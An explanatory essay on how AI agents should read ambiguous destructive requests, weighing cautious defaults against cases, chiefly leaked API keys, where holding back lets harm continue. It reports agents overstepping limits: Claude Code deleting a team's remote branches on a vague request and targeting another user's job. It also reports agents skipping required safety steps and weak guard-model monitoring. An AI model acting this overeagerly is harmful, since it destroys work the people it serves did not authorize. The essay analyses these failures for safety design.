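# When the Least Destructive Reading of a Request Causes the Harm

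## The default of choosing the least destructive reading

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that runs commands on a computer, edits and deletes files, sends emails and operates other software on a person's behalf. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, so a request can have several plausible meanings. Under the least-destructive default, the agent follows the meaning that deletes, stops or disables the least, unless something overrides the rule. For example, it archives files instead of deleting them, pauses a program instead of killing it, and asks before doing anything that can't be undone.

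Choosing the least destructive reading is a good rule for most office work and programming. It works badly in a smaller number of cases, where whatever is left in place keeps doing harm, such as a password that strangers can read or a record that the law requires a company to erase.

### What makes a request ambiguous

Agents often receive instructions that leave out information they need. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this in programming tasks and split the agent's job into three steps: noticing that information is missing, asking a question aimed at the gap, and using the answer. An agent that guesses instead can produce poor work, misuse its tools or waste computing time.

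A request is ambiguous, as the term is used here, when it has at least two plausible meanings that would lead the agent to do different things. Suppose the manager of a small firm types "get rid of the old customer files" to an agent with access to the firm's shared drive and customer database. "Get rid of" has at least four readings.

| Reading | What the agent does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
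| Hide | Takes the files out of the folders that staff normally see | Everything, in the same place |
| Archive | Moves the files to separate storage, out of daily use | Everything, though retrieving it takes some effort |
| Delete | Removes the files from the live system | Backups, and often stray copies such as email attachments |
| Purge | Removes the files from the live system, the backups, caches and other copies | Nothing that anyone can retrieve |

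"Old" is also unclear. It could mean customers who have not ordered for three years, customers who have closed their accounts, or outdated versions of files about customers who still order every week. The agent has to decide both what to do and which files to do it to, since even a mild action can cause trouble if it is applied to the wrong ones.

The least destructive reading is the plausible meaning that would delete, stop or disable the least if carried out. Here that is probably hiding or archiving the narrowest sensible set of files. But if the manager has just complained that the drive is full, hiding the files is no longer a plausible reading, because it frees no space. The table ranks the four readings only by how much each one removes, so an agent that picks the top row without considering why the manager wants the files gone may do something harmless but useless.

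### How developers have written the rule

The fullest published statement of the default is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the relevant passage dates from September 12, 2025, when the company added two principles for agents that can act in the world. One limits the agent to a scope of action agreed with the user, and the other, "Control and communicate side effects", deals with damage the agent might do while carrying out a task.

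In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to the goal. Examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and widening someone's access to a system. The model should prefer approaches that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, preferably by the model itself rather than the user. Before an irreversible step, it should try to limit what could go wrong, for instance by making a backup, doing a trial run or keeping a clear record of what it did. When the user's goals are unclear, the model should err towards caution, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding".

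OpenAI gives two examples of the mistake it wants to avoid. In one, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In the other, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user agrees. In the reply marked as wrong, it simply starts unsubscribing and deleting.

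But the user in that example said "deleting", so the request was ambiguous mainly about which newsletters counted as unread. OpenAI's example therefore extends the default beyond ambiguous requests, since the assistant proposes a milder substitute for something the user plainly asked for. With promotional emails, this adds one extra message and perhaps uses a little storage. Proposing a milder substitute when a user asks to delete a former customer's medical details would be much more harmful, particularly if the user agreed without thinking about it.

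Limiting an agent to an agreed scope of action also favors the less destructive reading. OpenAI allows no exception to this limit, even when a step outside the scope appears to be in the user's best interest; the agent should report the problem and ask for permission. For example, an agent that finds a working password while tidying a folder may warn the user but may not disable the password. OpenAI also makes inaction the fallback when two of its highest-level rules conflict. These rules treat doing nothing as the safe choice, which it usually is.

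OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the company moved the side-effects principle from "root" level, where users cannot override it, to "user" level, where they can do so explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the new text gives clearer directions on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. It is unclear how much the move changes. thezvi regrets it, but also reports the view of Opus, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That view seems about right for a user who writes "delete them, and the backups too".

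The level of the rule matters more when nobody has written anything so clear. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, whereas hints in the context can also override the document's weakest rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines. A live password in a folder is a strong hint that gentle treatment is wrong, but it is not an instruction from the user. The rule itself still leaves some room for judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the advice on side effects as a list of considerations for the model to weigh against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and well.

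Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related rule for the permission classifier, a second model that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. Although OpenAI's rule covers how the agent should choose and Anthropic's covers what a checker should let through, both treat an unclear request for destruction in much the same way.

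### Why caution is the default

The argument for the default is that an agent should risk the mistake that is small and can be corrected. If the agent asks or archives when the manager wanted the files deleted, the manager loses a minute and then gets the deletion, but if it deletes them when the manager wanted an archive, the firm may lose the files for good.

Anthropic's incident log contains a case of the second mistake. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on one programmer's machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that the whole team may share. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says its newer permission system would block this because the request was vague, the action was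 destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The least-destructive default would have caught the error at two points. Local branches were the narrower reading of "branches", and a mistake there would have affected one person's machine instead of the team's server. The agent could also have stopped after making the list, which changed nothing, and the user could have seen within seconds that it contained the wrong branches.

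In a second incident from the same log, the problem was the target. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a cluster, a group of shared computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. As Anthropic points out, that job could have belonged to somebody else. The meaning of "cancel" was fairly clear, so choosing a milder reading of it would have helped only a little, by making the wrong person's work easier to restart. The agent needed to confirm which job the user meant. An agent can understand an instruction and still misjudge the action's blast radius, the engineering term for everything an action can affect if it goes wrong.

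These are a developer's own examples, which Anthropic adapted to illustrate a product, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They do show that the error is real and that it comes from agents trying to be useful, a pattern Anthropic calls "overeager".

The weaker half of the argument is the claim that asking is little trouble. That holds for one question but not for a hundred a day, because people stop reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 93% of the permission requests they see, and describes a fatigue in which they no longer pay close attention to what they approve. OpenAI likewise warns that constant requests to confirm trivial steps could train users to accept everything. An agent that always asks may therefore get permission for the very deletion that the question was supposed to prevent. The argument also assumes that nothing gets worse while the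 agent waits for an answer, which is false in the cases where the milder action does more harm.

### What can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with tolerable effort or expense, and soon enough for it to matter. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree and depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. The manager can bring back a hidden file with a click, but getting a file out of an archive may take an afternoon. A deleted file can be restored only if a backup exists and nobody has overwritten it, so the same command can be reversible on Monday and irreversible a month later. Even the deleted branches may have been recoverable, since a colleague who had worked on one would probably still have had a copy.

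Restoring a system to its earlier state does not necessarily undo the consequences of changing it. If an agent shuts down a web shop by mistake, the owner can restart it an hour later, but the customers who went elsewhere in that hour do not come back. Leaving things alone can have permanent consequences too. If a firm leaves old customer files in a folder that anyone on the internet can open, it can close the folder later but cannot take back the copies strangers have already made.

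That last example involves a different kind of harm from deletion. Information security traditionally distinguishes three properties of data: availability, confidentiality and integrity. Availability means that the people who need the data can get at it, and a firm loses this when it loses its customer files. Confidentiality means that nobody else can get at the data, and it is lost when the data is exposed. Integrity means that the data is accurate and that no one has altered it without authority. An agent that merges two customers' records by mistake damages integrity, because some files are now wrong even though all of them are still there.

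The least-destructive default mostly protects availability. It also helps protect integrity when the agent saves the original before changing something. But it can weaken confidentiality, because every copy the agent keeps can leak, and a backup cannot undo a leak the way it can restore a lost file.

The published rules partly cover exposure. OpenAI lists sending sensitive data to a website as a side effect to avoid, and gives the example of an assistant putting a user's social security number in a web address. Anthropic treats uploading a possibly private script to a public site as something to block. In both examples the agent's own action would cause the exposure, so holding back prevents it. The situation is harder if exposure or other damage is already under way when the request arrives, because holding back then lets it continue.

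The least destructive reading causes harm in four kinds of case. Deleting the text that contains a leaked password or access key doesn't stop it from working. Archiving a person's data does little for them if they have the right to have it erased, because the archive still holds it. If an agent only slows down a program that is out of control or running up a bill, the program keeps doing damage at a lower rate. And if the owner of a hijacked account revokes only part of its access, the intruder may still have a way back in.

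## How a milder action can cause the greater loss

An action's mildness is a good guide to the total loss only if the agent's own action is the main thing that can go wrong. When something else is already doing damage, or soon will, the total also includes any damage the agent allows by holding back. The mildest action can then cause the greatest loss, and this can happen in four ways.

### Four mechanisms

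Suppose the small firm's customer list has ended up in a folder that anyone on the internet can open, and the manager tells the agent to "sort out that file". An agent that takes this as a request for tidying might move the list to an archive folder on the same public site. This keeps the list available to the firm but does nothing to protect its confidentiality, which was the real concern. If the agent had taken the list offline by mistake, someone could have put it back in minutes, but a leak can't be undone.

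Sometimes keeping a file is wrong even if no outsider ever sees it. If another company emails its payroll file to the firm by accident and the firm promises to destroy it, archiving the file breaks the promise. Archives are useful because people can recover what is in them, which is what the other company wants to prevent, so storing the file more securely doesn't help. The same goes for personal data that the law requires a company to erase.

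Harm can also grow while the agent waits. Suppose a faulty program is sending every customer the same invoice every ten minutes, and the agent asks the manager whether to stop it. She is in a meeting and answers three hours later, after each customer has received eighteen more invoices. If she had been at her desk, asking first would have done almost no harm.

Partial measures fail for a different reason. With many tasks, half the work brings about half the benefit, so deleting half the old files frees roughly half the space. Locking someone out of a system is different because they may be able to use their remaining access to regain what they lost. Suppose an intruder has stolen a staff member's password and the login of an administrator who can reset passwords. Changing only the staff password is milder because it disables one account instead of two, but it keeps the intruder out of that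 account for a few minutes at most, since they can use the administrator's login to reset the password again.

These mechanisms often occur together. A leaked access key, for example, combines exposure with a harm that becomes more likely by the hour. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behavior in agents, lists inaction among real-world harms, but only in a catch-all category.

### What it costs to wait

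Developers often justify asking first on the grounds that it is cheap. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the coding agent's instructions that a user put online, contains the sentence "The cost of pausing to confirm is low" and contrasts this with the possibly very high cost of an unwanted action. The copy may not match the instructions Anthropic uses now, but the premise is common enough to be worth testing. Six quantities are enough for a rough test:

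- p is the chance that the person wants decisive action, such as deleting a key.
- L is the loss if the agent takes that action needlessly.
- H is the loss if the harm strikes.
- λ is the rate at which the harm strikes, in expected strikes per hour.
- T is the number of hours until someone answers.
- c is the cost of a holding step, a reversible action that stops the harm at once while a person decides.

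If the harm is equally likely to strike at any moment, the chance that it strikes within T hours is 1−e^(−λT). The expected loss from asking and waiting is then p·H·(1−e^(−λT)). The factor p reflects the assumption that the harm is real only when the person wants decisive action. The expected loss from acting at once is (1−p)·L, where L is the loss from a needless action and 1−p is the chance that the action is needless. The loss from a holding step is c whether or not the person wants decisive action, as long as the step stops the harm completely.

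In an invented example, a developer finds an access key to the firm's cloud account in a public code repository and tells the agent to "take care of it". There is a 90% chance that she wants the key to stop working (p=0.9). A break-in would cost $50,000 (H). Deleting a key that the firm still needs would cost $20,000 (L), because someone would have to rebuild the services that use it. Deactivating the key without deleting it would cause $500 of disruption (c), and she would take three hours to answer a question (T).

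| Option | Average cost | λ = 1 per hour | λ = 0.01 per hour | λ = 0.001 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | p·H·(1−e^(−λT)) | about $42,760 | about $1,330 | about $135 |
| Delete the key at once | (1−p)·L | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Deactivate the key, then ask | c | $500 | $500 | $500 |

With one expected strike per hour, there is a 95% chance that an intruder gets in before the developer answers, and waiting costs more than twenty times as much as deleting the key. Asking would be cheaper than deactivation only if she answered within about 40 seconds, and cheaper than deletion only if she answered within three minutes. With one expected strike in a thousand hours, or about six weeks, asking is the best choice. At roughly one strike in eleven days, waiting three hours and deactivating the key both cost $500. For leaked keys, researchers can estimate the strike rate λ by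 planting a key and timing its first use.

So the premise about pausing holds when either λT or H is small. Whether waiting costs less than deletion can depend on the time of day. At one strike per hundred hours, a three-hour wait costs about $1,330, which is less than deletion. If the agent asks the same question at 9 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m. the next day, the wait costs about $5,090, which is more than deletion.

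T. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, reports finding a paragraph in Claude Code that tells the agent the user isn't watching and can't answer questions mid-task. The agent is therefore supposed to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. Milco complains that the agent then goes ahead without asking while he is sitting there, able to answer. The paragraph can also cause a problem when the user really is away for hours, because the agent stops before destructive actions that may be urgent. It could still deactivate a key, which is reversible, if it judged that the step followed from the request.

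In practice the agent seldom knows T. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available in any given period only with some probability. The model counts each period of delay, each question and each answer as a loss. The paper shows that the best question for the person to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so no agent can work out the right order from its own task alone. An agent that has other work can also do better by asking sooner, because it loses less time while it waits.

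If the developer's answer arrives at random in a similar way, after three hours on average, the chance that the intruder gets in first becomes λT/(1+λT). At one strike per hour that is 75% instead of 95%, since she sometimes answers quickly. Waiting then costs $33,750, so the ranking doesn't change.

Other research on clarification focuses on the burden on the user. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when the expected improvement in the result justifies the user's time and effort. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes the drawbacks of asking as interruption and latency. These measures work when the delay only makes a report late. The risk of a break-in during the delay needs its own term in the calculation, because the loss may be far larger than the value of the user's time.

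The holding step has a precedent in older work on how agents and people share control. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), an agent that hands a decision to a person can limit how long it waits for a reply. It can also change the arrangements between team members to relieve the time pressure, though this has a stated drawback. Deactivating a key does much the same. It costs the firm $500, but the developer can then take three hours without an intruder getting in.

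### Where the comparison can mislead

The agent has to estimate p in the formula, and the estimate may be poor. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.5. It will expect deletion to cost $400 and choose it over a $500 holding step, although deletion really costs $10,000 on average. The holding step costs $500 whatever p is, which is a strong reason to prefer holding steps wherever they exist, probably stronger than the savings in the table.

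The average loss also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent in the same situation. If its mistakes are independent, about 100 firms lose $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. If every copy misreads the request in the same way, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 firms lose their keys, for a total of $20 million, and a 90% chance that none does. The expected loss is the same, but a support team that can help 100 firms may be unable to help 1,000. Waiting can also cause simultaneous losses if one flaw exposes all the keys at once.

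The choice also depends on whose losses the firm counts. Suppose $10,000 of the $50,000 loss falls on the firm and the rest on its customers. At one strike per hundred hours, waiting costs the firm about $266, so if it counts only its own money, it will prefer asking to a $500 holding step. Waiting costs $1,330 once the customers' losses are included, which makes the holding step better. The firm can make the opposite error if the needless deletion would hurt somebody outside it.

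Holding steps also have limits. The $500 figure assumes that the step stops the harm. If the agent overlooks a second key that intruders use a tenth as often as the first, the expected loss over three hours is about $11,660 on top of the $500. Deletion would be cheaper in this example if it removed both keys. The disruption may also grow with T, because a service that relies on the key stays down until someone answers. If the firm has no right to keep some data, the loss comes from keeping it, so a holding step can at best limit its use for a while.

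### Why inaction counts as harmless

Research on side effects contains a similar gap. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. Designers can't list everything that might break, so researchers add a general penalty for changing the environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) defines the agent's total reward as r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the environment has moved from a baseline state, and β sets the weight given to d.

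Relative reachability, the measure used for d, measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach each state of the world than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use attainable utility instead. They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them. The penalty for taking action a in state s is the sum, over those goals, of |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|, where Q is the most the agent could expect to achieve for the goal after that action and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. If the agent does nothing, a and ∅ are the same, so every term is zero. This is deliberate, as the method "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

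In an invented example, the firm might want to reach any of ten future states. If the agent leaves the leaked key alone, an intruder wrecks the account and only four states remain reachable. If it deletes the key, nine remain reachable, and the one lost is among those four because it needed the old key. When both choices are compared with inaction over a period that includes the break-in, relative reachability gives deletion a penalty of 1/10 for the lost state and gives inaction a penalty of zero. It gives no credit for the six states that deletion saves. A penalty on every change, as in attainable utility, also counts those six states against the agent, so the penalty for deletion rises to 7/10 and would be higher if deletion prevented more damage.

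Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from evading correction.

A high enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. If r clearly includes a reward for stopping the intruder, the agent will delete the key as long as β isn't too large. An ambiguous request is more dangerous because r may not account for the leak, and the agent's choice then depends only on the penalty.

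Designers chose inaction as the baseline because the obvious alternative, comparing the world with its starting state, worked badly. Krakovna and colleagues tested that alternative in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square. With either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty, it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible and the penalty covered all irreversible change, whoever caused it. When the baseline was inaction instead, the agent left the sushi on the belt.

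*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but these are not the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. The paper adds that the baseline represents what happens by default and is not meant as a safe course of action. That seems right for a robot carrying a box. An agent that were responsible for every bad outcome within reach would have a reason to interfere everywhere, which is also why OpenAI confines its models to an agreed scope. But it is a mistake to infer that leaving something alone was safe from the fact that the agent did not cause the outcome.

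The choice of baseline also matters. Turner and colleagues worried about a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from disposal, then throws the vase away to restore what would have happened without it. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. Krakovna and colleagues found a drawback in this. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, an agent that had pasted an access key into a public file a few steps earlier would gain nothing by removing it.

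Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object more generally that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Starting the comparison from the moment the agent took over doesn't help if the car was already moving, and an agent that arrives in the middle of a break-in has much the same problem. They suggest comparing with a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that such policies take time to design and are not always feasible.

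### Newer ways of counting what an agent allows

Inaction remains a common reference point. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the step-by-step version, again with no penalty for not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) models an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes and whose cautious option is to do nothing. Doing nothing makes sense when the danger comes from acting in unfamiliar situations. Language models may themselves be biased towards inaction, which *OMIT the Action* (2026) sets out to measure.

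Other researchers leave the choice of reference open. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from an action's expected outcome for the harm the action does relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from a baseline policy. If the reference is "deactivate the key and ask", leaving the key live counts as harm. Under the counterfactual account of harm described in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so a decision to wait can also be harmful.

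*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the line between benefit and detriment at the value that results if no agent is deployed. This differs from the inaction baseline because people can go on acting when there is no agent. Without one, the developer would probably have deleted the leaked key herself within minutes. An agent that accepts the job and then waits three hours leaves her worse off than if she had no agent, so its restraint counts as a detriment.

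*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) comes closest to the reasoning behind a holding step. It treats side-effect penalties as a method for agents that will learn the true objective only after a delay, and concludes that these agents should stay able to carry out a wide range of plausible objectives. Deactivating the key does this well, because the developer can still have it deleted or switched back on. If the key stays live, an intruder may remove both options before she answers.

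The most direct answer is to count the steps the agent should have taken but didn't. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these missing steps obligations in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. In one of their examples, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a web application. The agent did nothing forbidden and the feature passed its tests, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login stayed usable for longer than it should have.

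They then examined only the agent runs that produced working code on a coding benchmark. The model GLM-5.3 skipped a required safety step in 56.92% of these runs and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Some runs had both faults. Another AI model labeled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the wide gap for GLM-5.3.

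Guard models, which monitor agents for unsafe behavior, could in principle catch such omissions. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 240 runs that two engineers had checked. Half of the runs had missing steps. The best model found 48.97% of the missing steps, and none produced the complete list more than 10.00% of the time. Incomplete lists matter especially for partial measures, because 80% of the faulty runs lacked more than one step. A guard that they trained for this purpose raised the share of tasks an agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

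These results come from coding tasks, where many of the missing steps finish the agent's own work, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent would treat a danger it merely came across. But one of the invented scenarios used to train the guard shows how poorly a single ranking by mildness fits an agent's own unfinished work. An agent decrypts a backup of customer invoices into a temporary file, which an attacker's program running under the same account can read. To finish safely, the agent must keep the encrypted backup and the restored records and delete the temporary file.

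## Leaked credentials: why removing the text does not disable the key

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use an account. The service carries out the request if the string is on its list of valid keys, regardless of where the sender got it. Deleting the key from a file does not remove it from that list, so anyone who has already copied the key can keep using the account.

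An agent can easily miss that removing a leaked key from the code does not disable it, because requests usually mention the file. A developer who notices a key in public code might type "get that key out of the repo", but she probably wants strangers to lose access to the account. If the agent only deletes the text, anyone who has already copied the key can still use it.

### One key and six responses

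Suppose the small firm's developer has uploaded a settings file to a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and the file contains the key to the firm's cloud account. GitHub uses Git, which stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files at one moment. It has an identifier called a hash and points back to the commit before it. A branch is a name attached to its newest commit, so anyone who starts there can follow these links back through every earlier version.

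In the mildest response, the agent replaces the key in the file with a placeholder and pushes a new commit. Visitors who open the file now see the placeholder, but the previous commit still contains the key, and Git's normal history view displays it.

Making the repository private hides both commits from the public, but it doesn't affect existing clones on other people's computers or forks under other GitHub accounts. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, suggests this step for owners who can't revoke the key. It gives them more time, although the key has probably reached other sites already.

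Deleting the repository destroys the firm's own copy of the project on GitHub but leaves outside copies intact. It can also make the leak harder to fix, according to *Leaked and Still Live*, a 2026 study by Truffle Security, another company that sells a secret scanner. Once the file is gone, the owner may no longer be able to tell which key leaked and needs revoking. An agent should therefore record which key leaked before deleting anything.

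Rewriting history takes the most work. A tool remakes every commit from the leak onwards without the key, and a forced push then replaces the old series on GitHub with the new one. The old commits still exist, although no branch leads to them. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists three places where they can survive: other people's clones and forks; GitHub's cached views, which are stored pages that still open for anyone who has the commit's hash; and pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes and which keep their own references to commits.

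Old commits of this kind often contain working keys. The security researcher Brizinov searched public GitHub for commits that developers had removed by force push since 2020 and found thousands of active secrets, as he describes in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. One secret gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, an open-source project that many large companies rely on. Istio's team revoked it soon after he reported it.

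The most destructive repository action is no better than the mildest at disabling the key. Overwriting a line doesn't disrupt the team's work and rewriting the history may disrupt it for days, but the cloud provider still accepts the key after either one.

Deactivating the key works because it happens at the provider. The provider keeps the key on its list, marked as inactive, and refuses every request that uses it. Copies in clones, forks and caches are useless while the key is inactive. The firm's own programs that rely on the key also stop working, but the developer can reactivate it if something important breaks.

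Deleting the key at the provider keeps out the same people as deactivating it, but permanently. Deactivation alone leaves a risk that a colleague who finds a service down will reactivate the leaked key to get it running again. The sensible sequence is to deactivate the key at once, issue a new one, move the firm's programs to it, and delete the old key when nothing needs it. In a routine rotation, the firm would put the new key in place first to avoid an interruption. After a leak, that order would leave the exposed key working while people update their programs, so Truffle Security tells owners to invalidate it first.

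Deleting a key may not disable it immediately. TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable* reports on ten trials in which the security firm Aikido deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests with it. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google regards this as a known delay while the change spreads through its systems, and closed the report without a fix. Aikido recommends allowing 30 minutes and watching for unexpected use in the meantime. An agent should check that the provider rejects the key, more than once if necessary, before reporting that it is disabled. An intruder may also have used the key to create other credentials, which need revoking separately.

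### How often people stop at the text

In autumn 2025, Truffle Security scanned the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket and found more than 22,000 secrets that still worked. It reported them to their owners and to partner companies, but when it tested them again six months later, 80.9% still worked. It also checked the Git histories to see what the owners had tried.

| What happened after the leak | Share | Counted as a share of |
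|---|---|---|
| No attempt at a fix | 63.7% | Developers |
| Owner overwrote the file | 33% | Repositories with live secrets |
| Owner removed a secret, then put it or another one back | 5.9% | Repositories |
| Owner deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% | Cases |
| Owner rewrote the history | 0.9% | Cases |

The company counted developers in one row and repositories or cases in others, so the rows aren't shares of a single total. The 33% covers only repositories whose secrets still worked, so it leaves out anyone who overwrote the file and also revoked the key. It shows that overwriting is the usual failed fix, but not how often people overwrite a file without revoking the key.

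*CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, by Truffle Security, reports that in more than half the cases where developers removed the file, they never rotated the key. Truffle Security also followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that 74% were still valid after 31 days. Owners who revoked a key almost always did so within three days. If an agent says on the first day that it has removed the key, the owner may let those three days pass without revoking it.

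Many leaked credentials keep working for years. Nearly 70% of a set of secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. New secrets leak much faster than these old ones are disabled, and GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that the live credentials in a large snapshot of public code had been exposed for a median of 784 days.

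Both companies sell tools that find leaked secrets, so they benefit when the problem looks large. The number of live keys is also a poor measure of damage. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports a median bill of three cents for July 2026 among the accounts whose spending the researchers could read. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.) Truffle Security says the typical leaked key opens an abandoned experiment. But nine of the accounts had spent more than $10,000 that month, and 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's account.

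H, the loss if an intruder uses the key, therefore varies enormously between keys, and you can't tell from the string alone how large it is. Even if the account is abandoned, there is little reason to leave its key active, since nothing would stop working if the owner disabled it.

The better reason to check first is that some keys are meant to be public. A Google Maps key normally appears in a web page's code, where any visitor can read it. It starts with the same characters as a key for Gemini, Google's AI model, which someone else could use to run up a bill. Truffle Security notes that a scanner can't tell the two apart by pattern, and GitHub doesn't block either kind when a developer uploads it. An agent that revoked every key it found in public code would break the map on the firm's contact page.

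### How soon somebody tries the key

Truffle Security measured how quickly strangers pick up leaked keys by planting AWS keys in public repositories on three sites. The keys gave no real access but sent an alert when someone tried them. The company recorded 43 uses on GitHub in the first hour, two on GitLab, and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours. It attributes the difference to how easily automated programs can find new code on each site, and says that owners on GitHub have about five minutes before scanners arrive.

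These numbers give a rough estimate of λ, the rate at which harm occurs. Most of the 43 uses were only checks that the key was valid, and some may have come from researchers. But if just one came from a thief, λ would be about one per hour. That is the highest rate in the earlier worked example, where waiting for the developer's answer was by far the worst option.

The lack of activity on Bitbucket is only weak evidence of safety. With a single planted key, 48 hours without a use are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one use every 16 hours. In the worked example, waiting was better than deactivation only if attacks came less than about once every eleven days, and establishing a rate that low would take more than a month without a use. Some scanners also recognize planted keys and avoid them, as the company acknowledges, so a real key might attract more attention.

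Automation can cut the wait before a leaked key is revoked to seconds. Truffle Security set up a GitHub workflow that scans each upload and revokes any working GitHub access token it finds. In a demonstration, a script used a token twice a second while the researchers uploaded it to a repository, and GitHub began refusing the token 12 seconds after the upload. No business depended on the token, so the demonstration doesn't show how much disruption revocation would cause. The disruption may be modest for this kind of token, because GitHub emails the owner an explanation and a link for creating a replacement.

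Truffle Security says that in many organizations, the developer who leaked a key doesn't have permission to revoke it. An agent that can edit the code but can't reach the cloud account has the same problem. It may only be able to overwrite the file, which does little harm as long as it tells the developer that the key still works and that someone with access to the account needs to disable it now.

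### A repository taken down while its keys still worked

Removing a leaked key from public view does not disable it, as a leak at the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows. In May 2026 a GitGuardian researcher found a public repository named "Private-CISA", where one of the agency's contractors kept passwords for dozens of internal systems and administrator keys to three AWS accounts. The repository had been public for six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the GitHub account went offline soon after the agency learned of the leak, but the AWS keys remained valid for another 48 hours.

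Another key in the repository gave administrator rights over the agency's code repositories on GitHub. After the takedown, Truffle Security's researchers rebuilt the repository's contents from public archives. On May 20, two days after the leak became news, they found that this key still worked. Someone had revoked it by the next day, but *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* lists other tokens that were still active. Keys of this type seem easy to overlook. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked ones that still worked, some with administrator access.

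The agency's staff would have known that a key still works after the file containing it is removed. Taking the repository offline was one action, but rotating the credentials involved more than ten different procedures and at least six suppliers, by Truffle Security's count. CISA says in its review that its complex systems slowed the rotation, and that it had no written plan for GitHub leaks and had to draw one up during the response. It did save a copy of the repository, which let it work out later what had leaked.

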